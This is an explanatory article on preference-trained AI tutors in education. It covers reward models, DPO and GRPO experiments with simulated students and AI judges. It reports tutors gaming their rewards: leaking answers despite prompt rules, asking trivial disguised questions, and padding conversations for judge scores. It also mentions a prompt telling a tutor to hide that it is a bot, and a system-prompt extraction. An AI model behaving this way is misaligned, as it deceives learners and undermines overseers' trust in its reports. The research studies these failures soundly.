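# Preference-trained AI tutors and supportive agents in education: where they are used and how their objectives can harm learners

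## Supportive AI agents in education and what they are trained to do

Supportive AI agents in education are language models, programs that generate text, used to work alongside learners during a task. They may question a pupil about a wrong answer, join a group's discussion or supply the next turn of a story. For earlier software tutors such as AutoTutor, people had to write every teaching move, subject fact and feedback rule by hand, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues of research since 2022. Today one written instruction can turn a general-purpose model into a fluent tutor, and products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo reach millions of students.

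Companies usually adjust these general-purpose models through preference training, which teaches them to favour replies that people, or other models, judged better in comparisons. A reply can win such a comparison without making the learner any more able to do the next problem alone. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) raise a similar concern about education in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. They argue that common preference-training methods don't account for how other people in a conversation reinterpret an agent's advice, and that this matters as preference-trained agents enter real collaborative settings. Their example is "supportive" agents in learning environments, for which they cite work including the Institute for Student-AI Teaming (iSAT), a research institute led from the University of Colorado Boulder, and NarrativeGenie, a story generator. Their experiments used simulated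 groups with no human learners, so the concern is still a conjecture for classrooms.

### Four settings

The most familiar setting is one-to-one tutoring. In 2025, Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a family of models that Google tuned for teaching, with pupils aged 13 to 15 (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*). The trial assigned 74 of 165 pupils to tutoring, and a chat opened when one of them answered the first question of a study unit wrongly. In one session, a pupil had multiplied out some brackets correctly but combined the terms in x wrongly. LearnLM drafted a reply saying that the pupil was nearly there, pointing to the step to check, and asking "What's 2x – 10x?" Human tutors had to approve every message in the trial, and the tutor in this session deleted an emoji before sending the reply. The model's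 instructions required a "clipped, Socratic style" and one question at a time, and forbade it to give the answer.

In small-group work, the agent addresses several pupils who are also talking to each other. iSAT's Jigsaw Interactive Agent (JIA) supports the "jigsaw" method, in which each pupil studies one part of a topic and the group then pools what its members know. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Jigsaw Interactive Agent (JIA)* page, the agent offers tips on how the group is working together and hints when the group lacks a piece of information. *Piecing Together Teamwork* (Doherty, Perkoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for an activity about electronic sensors. The worksheet includes the question "What data can your sensor collect?", and a button sends JIA the message "Help me JIA!" If two pupils have written about their own sensors while a third has kept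 quiet, a fitting reply would ask the third what the moisture sensor measures. Filling in the missing line for them would also complete the worksheet, but it would remove the third pupil's reason to speak.

Story systems differ from both because a story has no correct answer. *NarrativeGenie* (Kumaran, Rowe and Lester, 2024) describes a system for game designers and players. The designer types a short overview, and the system turns it into a set of events, some of which must come before others, then adapts their order to what the player does. For example, the overview might describe a village well that has run dry and a player who must find out why. If the player ignores the miller, who was meant to give the first clue, and climbs down the well instead, the system can place the clue there and still lead to the designer's ending. A story partner for children would also have to decide at every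 turn how to adapt the plot, but the child would be both designer and player.

A learning companion is an agent presented as a peer or friend that accompanies a learner over time. ClassMeta comes close to this definition. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (2026) describes it as a set of agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, that play active students in virtual-reality lessons. They speak, gesture, take notes, ask and answer questions, remind classmates of points they missed and correct distracted behaviour. If no one answers a teacher's question, for instance, an agent might offer a first attempt and then ask the pupil beside it for a second. The agents act as peers, but the review's description does not include a relationship that lasts from week to week. The peer role is an established one, and *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a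 survey whose lead authors work at the education company Squirrel Ai Learning, lists it alongside tutors and teaching assistants.

### How preference training works

Training data for preferences comes in comparison pairs. Someone, or some model, looks at a prompt and two possible replies to it and marks one as better. Developers collect many thousands of these verdicts. One way to use them is to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The usual recipe ties the numbers to the verdicts through a probability:

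$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ is the losing one. Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a reply that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

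In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only for text that resembles its training data. *LearnLM* (2024), by Google's LearnLM Team, applies this process to teaching. Raters labelled replies by how well they followed written teaching instructions, and the labels were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Training on example conversations alone helped somewhat, but reinforcement learning did significantly better, which the team attributes to the fine distinctions that preference judgements capture in long conversations.

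The reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the intended goal. In tutoring, the rater's verdict replaces the learner's progress, and the reward model's score then replaces the rater's verdict. Adak and colleagues explain that scores for single replies are easy to optimise but just as easy to game, while outcomes that arrive many turns later are closer to learning but noisy and hard to attribute to particular replies from the tutor.

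Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

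The prompt $x$ contains everything before the reply, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to reply $y$, and $\theta$ is the set of internal numbers that training may change. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a reply. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how much a given shift counts, so when $\beta$ is large, a small departure from the starting model can satisfy the loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the data, and $\sigma$ is the same function as before.

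One of Eedi's questions asks for the value of $2r^2 - 4r$ when $r = -2$, which is 16. Suppose a pupil answers 0 because they squared −2 and got −4. One candidate reply gives the answer, explaining that the square of −2 is 4, so the expression equals 8 plus 8, or 16. Another gives a hint by asking what −2 times −2 is.

Suppose a rater prefers the hint to the full answer. Before training, the model and its frozen copy agree, so both fractions equal 1 and both logarithms equal 0. The loss for this pair is then $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the hint and halves that of the full answer, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5 \times (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69$. $\sigma$ of that is two thirds, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Because this change lowers the loss, training goes further in the same direction.

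If the rater had marked the full answer as the winner, the same change would have raised the loss to about 1.10, and training would have pushed the other way, towards giving answers. The formula does not include whether the pupil can square a negative number the next day. That can affect training only through whoever sets the label, and a person asked which reply is more helpful could reasonably pick the one that answers the question.

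The preference label also depends on the context of the reply. A teacher's instruction not to reveal answers is part of $x$, so the hint can be preferred under that instruction, while the full answer is preferred for an adult who wants to check a sum. The LearnLM Team relies on this by opening each training conversation with a description of the teaching wanted in that conversation. Google can then mix teaching data with data for ordinary assistance without training the model to respond the same way in both settings. The teaching behaviour therefore probably depends on someone supplying the instruction.

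### Told to teach, or trained to teach

AI tutors include general preference-trained assistants prompted to teach and models whose preference data consists of judgements about teaching. Discussions of AI tutors often treat these two quite different products as one.

ChatGPT's study mode, as OpenAI launched it in July 2025, is a clear case of the first. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) says the feature runs on custom instructions, written with teachers and education specialists, that steer the assistant towards guiding questions and hints instead of quick answers. The software developer Willison (2025) tried several ways of getting ChatGPT to reveal these instructions and got the same text each time, which he took to be the real prompt. OpenAI chose this approach because it could quickly revise a prompt in response to student feedback, though it acknowledged that the approach led to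 "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Students could also switch study mode off mid-conversation and return to the ordinary assistant.

LearnLM is the second kind, though the distinction is not sharp. Google first tuned a model on its own teaching data. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on training tutors with authentic learning data, reports that conversations with paid contractors who impersonated students proved too noisy to train on, and that Google turned to synthetic ones. Separate tuned models are costly to maintain while the underlying models keep improving, so Google later moved towards training a model to follow whatever teaching instructions it receives. LearnLM has therefore been trained on teaching preferences but still needs a prompt. It had a long prompt in the Eedi trial, which cannot separate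 the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

The other three systems fit the first description better, though none fits it perfectly. ClassMeta uses GPT-4, a general assistant that OpenAI tuned on human preferences, and has it play a classmate. JIA prompts a small open model from Mistral AI, partly because the system had to run on a laptop and partly because OpenAI's terms excluded children under 13. Doherty and colleagues describe this model as instruction-finetuned, meaning that its makers trained it on examples of instructions being followed, which is not in itself preference training. Kumaran and colleagues present NarrativeGenie as a framework around pretrained language models, so it probably relies on prompting too.

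The examples that Nath and colleagues cite are therefore rather weak. iSAT's agent for jigsaw groups is not clearly preference-trained, and NarrativeGenie's users were people making and playing games. The concern Nath and colleagues raise may well apply more to the products that pupils use at home than to the research systems they name. Prompted tutors also dominate the research. Of 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only 15 trained or otherwise optimised a model specifically for tutoring.

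Training on teaching preferences still relies on a proxy for learning. Raters judge which reply is better teaching instead of which is better overall, but an expert's view of good teaching is still an opinion about a transcript. The LearnLM Team had teaching experts play learners in conversations with several models, then had other experts read the transcripts. The readers preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model Google had built it from, by an average of 13% on the team's scale of preference strength. The experts who had played learners showed no substantial preference between the two, and some complained that LearnLM withheld answers when the student plainly needed one. Nobody in the exercise was trying to learn the material, and the team acknowledges that it is unclear how well such ratings translate into learning.

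### Success in practice and learning

Scaffolding is teachers' term for temporary help that fits what the learner can already do and that the teacher withdraws as understanding grows. For the pupil who squared −2 wrongly, a tutor might start by asking what −2 times −2 is, give only a reminder to check the sign on the next problem, and then give no help. Answer leakage is the opposite failure, in which the tutor discloses the solution that the learner was meant to work out. This can happen partially, as when hints become so narrow that only one response remains. Unaided performance is what a learner can do once the AI is no longer available, and it is what schools want to improve.

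Pupils can succeed during practice and still fail when working alone, because a correct answer in practice depends on both the pupil and the help. If the tutor supplies the step that the pupil could not do, the answer improves at once, but the pupil skips the work that the exercise was meant to provide. Measures taken during practice cannot distinguish this from real understanding. They may even rank a tutor that gives answers above a better one that gives hints, because hints take longer and leave more attempts unfinished.

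The Eedi trial measured pupils at both points. After a mistake, a pupil got either a fixed written hint or a chat, and the chat was either with a human tutor or with LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The pupil then retried the same question, and later met the first question of the next unit before any help with it. The LearnLM Team and Eedi give these success rates:

| Support after a mistake | Same question, second try | First question of the next unit |
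|---|---|---|
| Fixed written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over the written hint is almost 28 points on the second try and 10 points on the next unit. The lead shrinks partly because the next unit covers a new topic, but judging the tutoring by the retried question alone would still greatly overstate what pupils carried forward. The second column also contains the trial's most quoted result, LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors working alone. Its 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, which includes no difference. Even this column is a modest test of learning, because the next unit builds directly on the last one and the trial had no examination months later.

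Withholding answers also has drawbacks. The supervising tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts. The most common reason was pace, which accounted for 44.3% of the changes, as the model kept asking questions after the pupil had understood or run out of patience.

### Four routes from objective to harm

The argument so far shows only that a training objective could harm learners, not that any has done so. There are four plausible routes to harm, one for each setting, though they overlap. Each is a hypothesis that requires training to favour some behaviour, the agent to show that behaviour with real learners, the learners to go along with it, and the learners to end up worse off than they would have been with some realistic alternative.

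The agent may do the learner's work. If raters or users reward complete and correct replies, the model will tend to give them, pupils will accept them, and practice will go well while unaided performance stalls. Adak and colleagues report that tutors tuned to give direct answers can score high on task success and low on teaching quality, which supports the early part of this chain. Checking the later part would require studying learners and testing them without the AI. However, a pupil who studies a full solution may learn a good deal from it, so giving full solutions is harmful only if pupils copy where they would otherwise have thought.

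An agent supporting a group could do harm by encouraging pupils to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two of three pupils believe the sound sensor can tell who is speaking, while the third correctly suspects that it only measures loudness. A message praising the group for reaching a decision would be pleasant to read and would move the worksheet along, but it would also lead the group to overlook the third pupil's objection. Nath and colleagues favour "friction", meaning interventions that make a group slow down and re-examine its reasons. A rater who reads one message at a time might score these interventions poorly. To show that training causes this harm, a study would have to compare groups that differ only in how their agent was trained, and record whether they settle on more wrong answers. Measuring only how quickly groups agree would prove little, because fast agreement can be wrong and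 a group that never agrees has not been helped either.

Authorship is harder to measure. A model trained to produce smooth, coherent text can continue any story, often with a more polished idea than the child's own. The child may accept every suggestion and finish with a good story that is mostly not theirs. This depends on how the agent offers its ideas, and perhaps on the child's age. Ratings of the finished story cannot detect the problem, because the agent's suggestions would raise them. Researchers instead have to count how many decisions about plot and character the child and the agent each made, and examine what the child later writes alone. An agent's suggestions may also help a hesitant child begin.

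The last route has two branches, sycophancy and attachment, which need different evidence. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic companion would confirm a pupil's mistake, and a tester can look for this in a single reply. Attachment takes weeks to form and depends on features that many tutors lack. LearnLM on Eedi, for example, had no record of earlier sessions, and one supervising tutor missed being able to greet a returning pupil by name. But among the experts who played learners for the LearnLM Team, those who found a tutor warmer were also more willing to use it again, so a developer who trained for return visits would probably also be training for warmth. How a tutor is presented matters too. The Eedi prompt contained an instruction for LearnLM to hide that it was a bot, and its stock replies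 to rude pupils included a reminder that "you are speaking to a real person". In the trial, a qualified teacher supervised every message, and the pupils knew that their tutors might use AI. A companion that worked alone under the same instructions would deceive them. Warmth can also keep a discouraged pupil working, so a finding that pupils like a companion or return to it would not by itself be evidence of harm. A study would have to show that they rely on it in place of other people, or that they give up sooner when it is gone.

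## Training experiments: tutors optimised against simulated students and AI judges

Researchers can test directly whether a training objective changes a tutor's behaviour by training two copies of a model on slightly different rewards and comparing them. Doing this with children would take thousands of conversations, and some children would get a tutor that the researchers expected to be bad. The experiments therefore use a simulated student (a model that plays the learner) and usually an AI judge (a language model that scores the tutor's replies). The results are good evidence of how a reward changes a tutor's behaviour, but they are very weak evidence of how that tutor would affect real pupils.

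### Rewarding the next correct answer

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) set out to train a tutor whose replies lead students to answer correctly. They used MathDial, a collection of conversations about school word problems. Crowd workers played the tutors, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played students who had made a mistake.

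For each turn, the team collected four candidate replies: the crowd worker's own, one from GPT-4o with the marking criteria in its prompt, and two from smaller Llama models with a generic prompt. They included the weaker models because DPO needs poor replies to contrast with good ones.

Every candidate then got two scores. A model called LLMKT read the conversation and estimated the chance that the student's next answer would be correct. GPT-4o marked the reply against a rubric, which asked whether it was accurate, moved the student forward, identified the error, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. It also gave an overall mark from 1 to 10. The team combined the two scores in a weighted sum:

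$$s = \lambda\, y + (1-\lambda)\, r$$

Here $y$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer, $r$ is the overall mark rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.5, controls how much each counts. Whenever the scores of two candidates for the same turn differed by more than 0.1, the team made them a preference pair with the higher-scoring one preferred, which gave 9,662 pairs. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate GPT-4o's replies, and then ran DPO on the pairs.

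On the test conversations, LLMKT estimated students' average probability of answering correctly at 0.65 after a reply from the trained tutor, 0.49 after one from GPT-4o and 0.45 after one from a human tutor. The trained tutor's rubric score was 9.37, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. No real students took part, which Scarlatos and colleagues call the most significant limitation of their work.

One of the paper's examples shows where the gain comes from. Chloe buys strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars per half dozen. The student forgets to subtract the cost and thinks she makes 60 dollars on each dozen. GPT-4o explained that half a dozen costs 25 dollars and so earns a profit of 5 dollars, then asked for the total again. LLMKT predicted a 0.59 chance of a correct answer. The trained tutor asked what 50 divided by 2 is, which raised the predicted chance to 0.84. Both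 replies scored 10 out of 10 on the rubric. If they had been training candidates, their combined scores would have been 0.795 and 0.92, and the tutor's easier question would have been marked as the preferred reply.

Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor raised its predicted score mainly by posing concrete, more feasible tasks. They write that most of these tasks took more than simple arithmetic, though some didn't. Breaking a problem into manageable steps is good teaching, and the trained tutor's reply gives away less than GPT-4o's does, but a student can halve 50 without noticing that profit means subtracting a cost. The reward for a correct next answer is the same whether the tutor explains better or asks for less, and no item in the rubric sets a minimum difficulty.

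The predictions are also rather unreliable. LLMKT ranks a turn that the student answered correctly above one that the student got wrong about 76% of the time, but the students in MathDial are simulated by GPT-3.5. Two university students also ranked replies by how likely they were to lead to a correct answer. On average, the trained tutor had better ranks and rubric marks than GPT-4o and the human tutors. On individual cases, though, the two raters hardly agreed with each other (a rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement) or with LLMKT (0.08). The 0.65 is therefore best read as evidence that DPO can raise LLMKT's output by a lot.

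### Rewarding the whole conversation

Training a tutor on single turns does not reward it for planning ahead. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded complete conversations of up to 16 turns. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team chose mathematics problems that the student model solved alone between 1% and 60% of the time. The tutor's prompt prohibited revealing the answer.

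When a conversation ended, the student model wrote eight final solutions, and the share that were correct became $r_{\text{sol}}$. A larger Qwen model then judged the transcript four times, twice for leaked answers and twice for a helpful teaching style. If all four verdicts were favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The reward for the conversation was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

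so a conversation that the judge accepts earns its solve rate, and one that the judge rejects earns its solve rate minus a penalty $\lambda$.

Suppose a student solves a problem 90% of the time when the tutor gives the solution away and 50% of the time when the tutor only guides. The reward is the solve rate, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if the judge rejects the conversation. The judge rejects the leaking conversation, which earns $0.9 - \lambda$, and accepts the guiding one, which earns 0.5, so guiding earns more only when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. The break-even penalty is always the difference between the two solve rates, so hard problems need a larger one. If the student solves a problem 10% of the time with guidance and 95% of the time when told the solution, $\lambda$ has to exceed 0.85. When $\lambda$ is above 1, every rejected conversation earns less than every accepted one.

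To train on these rewards, the team used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The tutor holds eight separate conversations about the same problem, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

$A_i$ is called the advantage. If it is positive, training makes everything the tutor wrote in conversation $i$ more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The algorithm doesn't train on the student's words, because only the tutor is learning. All of the tutor's turns in a conversation get the same credit, so a good early hint gets less credit if the tutor later gives away the answer.

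Suppose four of the eight conversations leak and four guide, with the same solve rates as before. Without a penalty, the mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so each leaking conversation has an advantage of +1 and each guiding conversation has an advantage of −1. The next version of the tutor will therefore leak more. With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the reward for a leaking conversation falls from 0.9 to 0.15, below the 0.5 for a guiding one, and the advantages swap signs.

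However, the penalty has no effect if the tutor leaks in all eight conversations. Subtracting $\lambda$ from every reward also lowers their mean by $\lambda$, so the penalty cancels out and the conversation that leaked most effectively still gets the highest advantage. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a "hard" version, which removes the incentive to leak effectively by giving every rejected conversation a reward of $-\lambda$, however well the student did.

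They tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems and had a model from another family, Google's Gemma 3, check for leaks:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
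| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Hard version, $\lambda = 1.0$ | 12.6 | 5.3% |

Only the penalty changed between the main runs of this experiment, so the results show that the objective caused the behaviour. Training the tutor on the student's success alone tripled the rate at which it leaked answers, even though its prompt still forbade it to reveal them. This matters for products that rely on a prompt to turn a general assistant into a teacher, because the model's training may override a written rule.

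The same method also produced a tutor that leaked the answer less than a fifth as often as the untrained model and nearly doubled the rise in the solve rate. Reinforcement learning on a student's success therefore need not be harmful if the reward also penalises giving away the answer strongly enough. The tutor with $\lambda$ at 1.0 leaked more than the one at 0.75, so I would not read much into the differences between neighbouring rows.

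### Why a simulated student's success rewards telling

The student model takes its two tests under different conditions. Before the tutoring, it is given only the problem. Afterwards, it is given the whole transcript and has to write out a complete solution. If the transcript contains the answer, the model only has to copy it.

The student model also can't learn in the ordinary sense. Training never updates it, so it starts every problem in the same state. Its solve rate measures only how much the transcript helps it solve the current problem, and few transcripts help more than one containing a full solution.

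The numbers fit this explanation. On problems like these, the student model alone was right about 25% of the time and the tutor model about 66%. The tutor trained without a penalty raised the student's rate by 36 points, to roughly 60%, which is about what the student would score by copying the tutor's answers. A stronger tutor would gain even more from leaking answers, because more of them would be right.

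Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test on new problems. In their reward, only the AI judge checks whether the tutor leaves the work to the student, and it can miss cases where the tutor doesn't. They noticed that tutors trained with a low penalty found shortcuts such as asking the student "2+3=?", which gives away the solution in the form of a question. Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor learned to ask similar easy questions.

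The judge's instructions also don't cover whether the tutor's mathematics is right. In one problem, someone presses the square root key on a calculator instead of the square key and gets 9. They must have entered 81, so the correct answer is 81 squared, or 6,561. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a conversation about this problem as an example of good guidance. The tutor, trained with $\lambda$ at 0.75, leads the student to 81, states that this is the correct answer, adds that it isn't giving the answer away, and congratulates the student on working it out alone. In their example of bad teaching on the same problem, another model does all the work and reaches 6,561. The solve rate would have penalised the wrong answer, but a judge assessing only teaching style could easily approve it.

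### Changing the signal

Other groups have tried to build rewards that cover more of what makes teaching good. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a judge score whole conversations on eight qualities, including accuracy, leak control, guidance and emotional support. If these scores were simply added up, qualities whose scores vary widely would dominate those whose scores barely move, so PEARL compares the conversations on each quality separately and then averages the results.

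The order of these two steps matters a great deal. Here is an invented group of four conversations with two scores each. The last two columns show the advantage when one averages the scores first, and when one compares first as PEARL does:

| Conversation | Leak control | Emotional support | Average first | Compare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and cool | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Strict and warm | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.21 | +1 |
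| Leaky and cool | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |
| Leaky and warm | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |

Leak control determines almost the whole result if the scores are averaged before conversations are compared. Comparing conversations on each score first gives a small difference in warmth as much weight as a large difference in leaking, so training no longer discourages a warm conversation that leaks. Even so, when Chang and colleagues switched to comparing first, their tutor's score for leak control rose from 74.1 to 84.7 out of 100. Equal weights are still a decision about what matters in teaching, and the method allows unequal ones.

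Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *EduAlign*, did without a simulated student and scored single replies for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity. They used GPT-5 to write and mark example answers for 330 combinations of subject, age group and task, and trained a reward model on the results. Their algorithm gives the most credit for improving whichever quality is furthest from full marks. It measures the shortfall on each quality as

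$$\left(1 - \frac{\mu}{5}\right)^2$$

where $\mu$ is the average score, out of 5, of eight replies to the same prompt. A reply earns credit according to how much the shortfall would grow without it. At the start of training, the smaller of their two models averaged about 4.06 for helpfulness and 2.75 for creativity. An extra point for creativity was therefore worth about 2.4 times as much as an extra point for helpfulness. A second step reduces the credit for replies that improve one quality at the expense of another.

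As intended, the training raised education experts' ratings of the smaller model from 3.12 to 4.09 for creativity and from 4.58 to 4.79 for helpfulness. I am less sure that raising these scores is the right target for a tutor. Helpfulness in EduAlign covers honest and responsible guidance, but a low creativity score is not in itself a reason to think that pupils need more creativity. A tutor trained this way can't exploit a gullible simulated student, but none of the three scores depends on what the learner does next, and Song and colleagues make no claim about learning.

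*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) takes a different approach and creates bad examples deliberately. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a faulty solution, and GPT-4.1 then spoiled one aspect of the reply, for example by adding a factual error, missing the mistake or revealing the answer. This produced 29,390 preference pairs for DPO, each targeting a known fault. The method depends on GPT-4.1 actually making the replies worse, but many that it had supposedly made less clear were just paraphrases, so the researchers gave those pairs half weight.

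Petukhova and colleagues' most useful result concerns factual accuracy. The best early version of their tutor often copied a number incorrectly from the problem or the student's work. They added 20,000 training pairs in which the rejected reply contained an altered number, and the share of replies that GPT-5 judged factually correct rose from 60% to 70%. On the same check, only 40% of replies from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor passed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the best version of Petukhova and colleagues' tutor could see the correct solution. Still, the lower score is consistent with how Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor was trained, since the judge used in its reward never checked the tutor's mathematics.

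Google's LearnLM is trained on the judgements of human raters, who assess how well replies follow a teacher's instructions. The reward does not include the student's success, so it does not directly reward the tutor for giving away answers. The outcome also depends on the instructions, since a tutor trained to follow them will carry out a poor lesson plan as faithfully as a good one. The method is expensive because it needs many human judgements.

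Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran their own test on LearnLM 2.0 Flash. It leaked the answer in only 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's solve rate by just 4.3 points, and they suggest that it may withhold too much. That is possible, and some experts who tried an earlier LearnLM had the same complaint. But a test in which the student can score higher by copying the tutor's answer will also underrate any tutor that doesn't give the answer away.

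Real tutors' messages can also serve as the preferred replies. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, paired what a tutor on Eedi wrote with a model's more average reply to the same pupil. Training on these pairs made the model sound more like individual tutors. It could not make the model favour replies that had worked, because the pairs don't include whether the pupil understood.

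### How closely simulated students match real ones

Many of these experiments depend on a language model behaving like a child who is stuck. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this on 1,911 chats between Eedi's tutors and middle-school pupils. They gave a simulated student the conversation up to some point, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared that with the pupil's actual message. One of their simulated students was GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used.

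That simulated student made the same kind of move as the real pupil, such as answering a question or acknowledging a point, in only half of the turns. When the real pupil made a mistake, it made the same mistake 2.2% of the time. Small models that the team trained on real chats matched the kind of move in up to 68% of turns, but none reproduced more than about 8% of the mistakes. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 19% of the mistakes, even with a summary of how the pupil behaved in that conversation.

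The prompted students were also unrealistically good. They gave correct answers and asked for information more often than real pupils, and less often went off topic or simply acknowledged the tutor. They also wrote longer messages. One prompted student averaged about eleven words per message, compared with about four for real pupils. When a tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while a prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

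All of this probably makes tutoring look easier than it is. A tutor that practises with articulate, attentive students rarely encounters the bare "yes" that may hide complete confusion. Adak and colleagues list recurring hazards of simulation, including fake confusion, simulated students who know too much, and biases shared by the simulated student and the judge.

Predicting a child's exact next message is a very demanding test. Two real pupils would often write different messages too, and nobody knows the best possible score. The simulated student in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment was also a smaller model than GPT-4.1.

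Using a weaker model, or telling a strong one to act weak, doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes a study of second-language reading in which Hayakawa and Saggion prompted models to perform like learners. The prompts could lower the models' scores but didn't reliably reproduce learners' mistakes. A tutor trained on such simulations may learn to correct errors that few children make.

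Chang and colleagues built a more elaborate simulated student for PEARL. It tracks which pieces of knowledge the student has mastered and has settings for traits such as attention and perseverance. Human experts who saw single replies could tell real pupils from this simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two simpler simulated students the figures were 63% and 65%, so the added detail made little difference to how real a single message looked.

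The finished tutor was also tested with the two simpler students, which were not used in its training, and it beat the untrained model by 11 to 15 points in every case. This is decent evidence that the tutor had not merely learned the quirks of one simulated student, though all three students are language models and may share quirks.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most serious attempt at realistic simulated students in *StudentSim*. They trained a model on the pooled records of many learners, then adapted a copy to each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing and mathematics. In chess, the copies predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time. GPT-5.4, a newer and much stronger general model, did so only 23% of the time when playing the same role.

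Their second measure, how often the simulated student reaches the correct answer after reading a tutor's guidance, is less convincing. The chess copies scored 0.91, but their moves were compared with a chess engine's, not with what the real players would have done after the same advice. A simulated student that always did as it was told would get a perfect score, whereas real learners misunderstand hints and sometimes ignore them. The measure also doesn't distinguish between using a hint and obeying a tutor who names the move, so it could again reward tutors for giving the answer.

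Yang and colleagues then used one of these simulated players as the reward for training a chess tutor. Expert players rated this tutor as more accurate, better guided and more personalised than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. This suggests that a more realistic simulated student produces a better tutor, at least in experts' judgement.

### Judges that a tutor can exploit

Training against an AI judge can also make a tutor's conversations longer than they need to be. When Chang and colleagues began reinforcement learning, their tutor's average score from the judge rose from 81.5 to 88.6, while its conversations grew from about 7 rounds to almost 17. They then reduced the reward for conversations longer than the shortest successful one in the group. Length fell back to about 7 rounds, and the average score was higher still, at 92.9, although the scores for guidance and adaptivity dropped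 a little. Much of the extra length was evidently padding that a pupil would have had to sit through.

Chang and colleagues' judge picked the same winner as experienced teachers in 82% of 300 pairs of conversations. Agreement was 94% on clear pairs and 69% on close ones. The close pairs are probably the better guide to the judge's accuracy during training, because GRPO-style methods compare several conversations by the same tutor about the same problem. Two other reward models made for education agreed with the teachers on only 51% and 46% of the pairs, which is close to chance. A tutor optimised against either might not have improved in any way a teacher would recognise.

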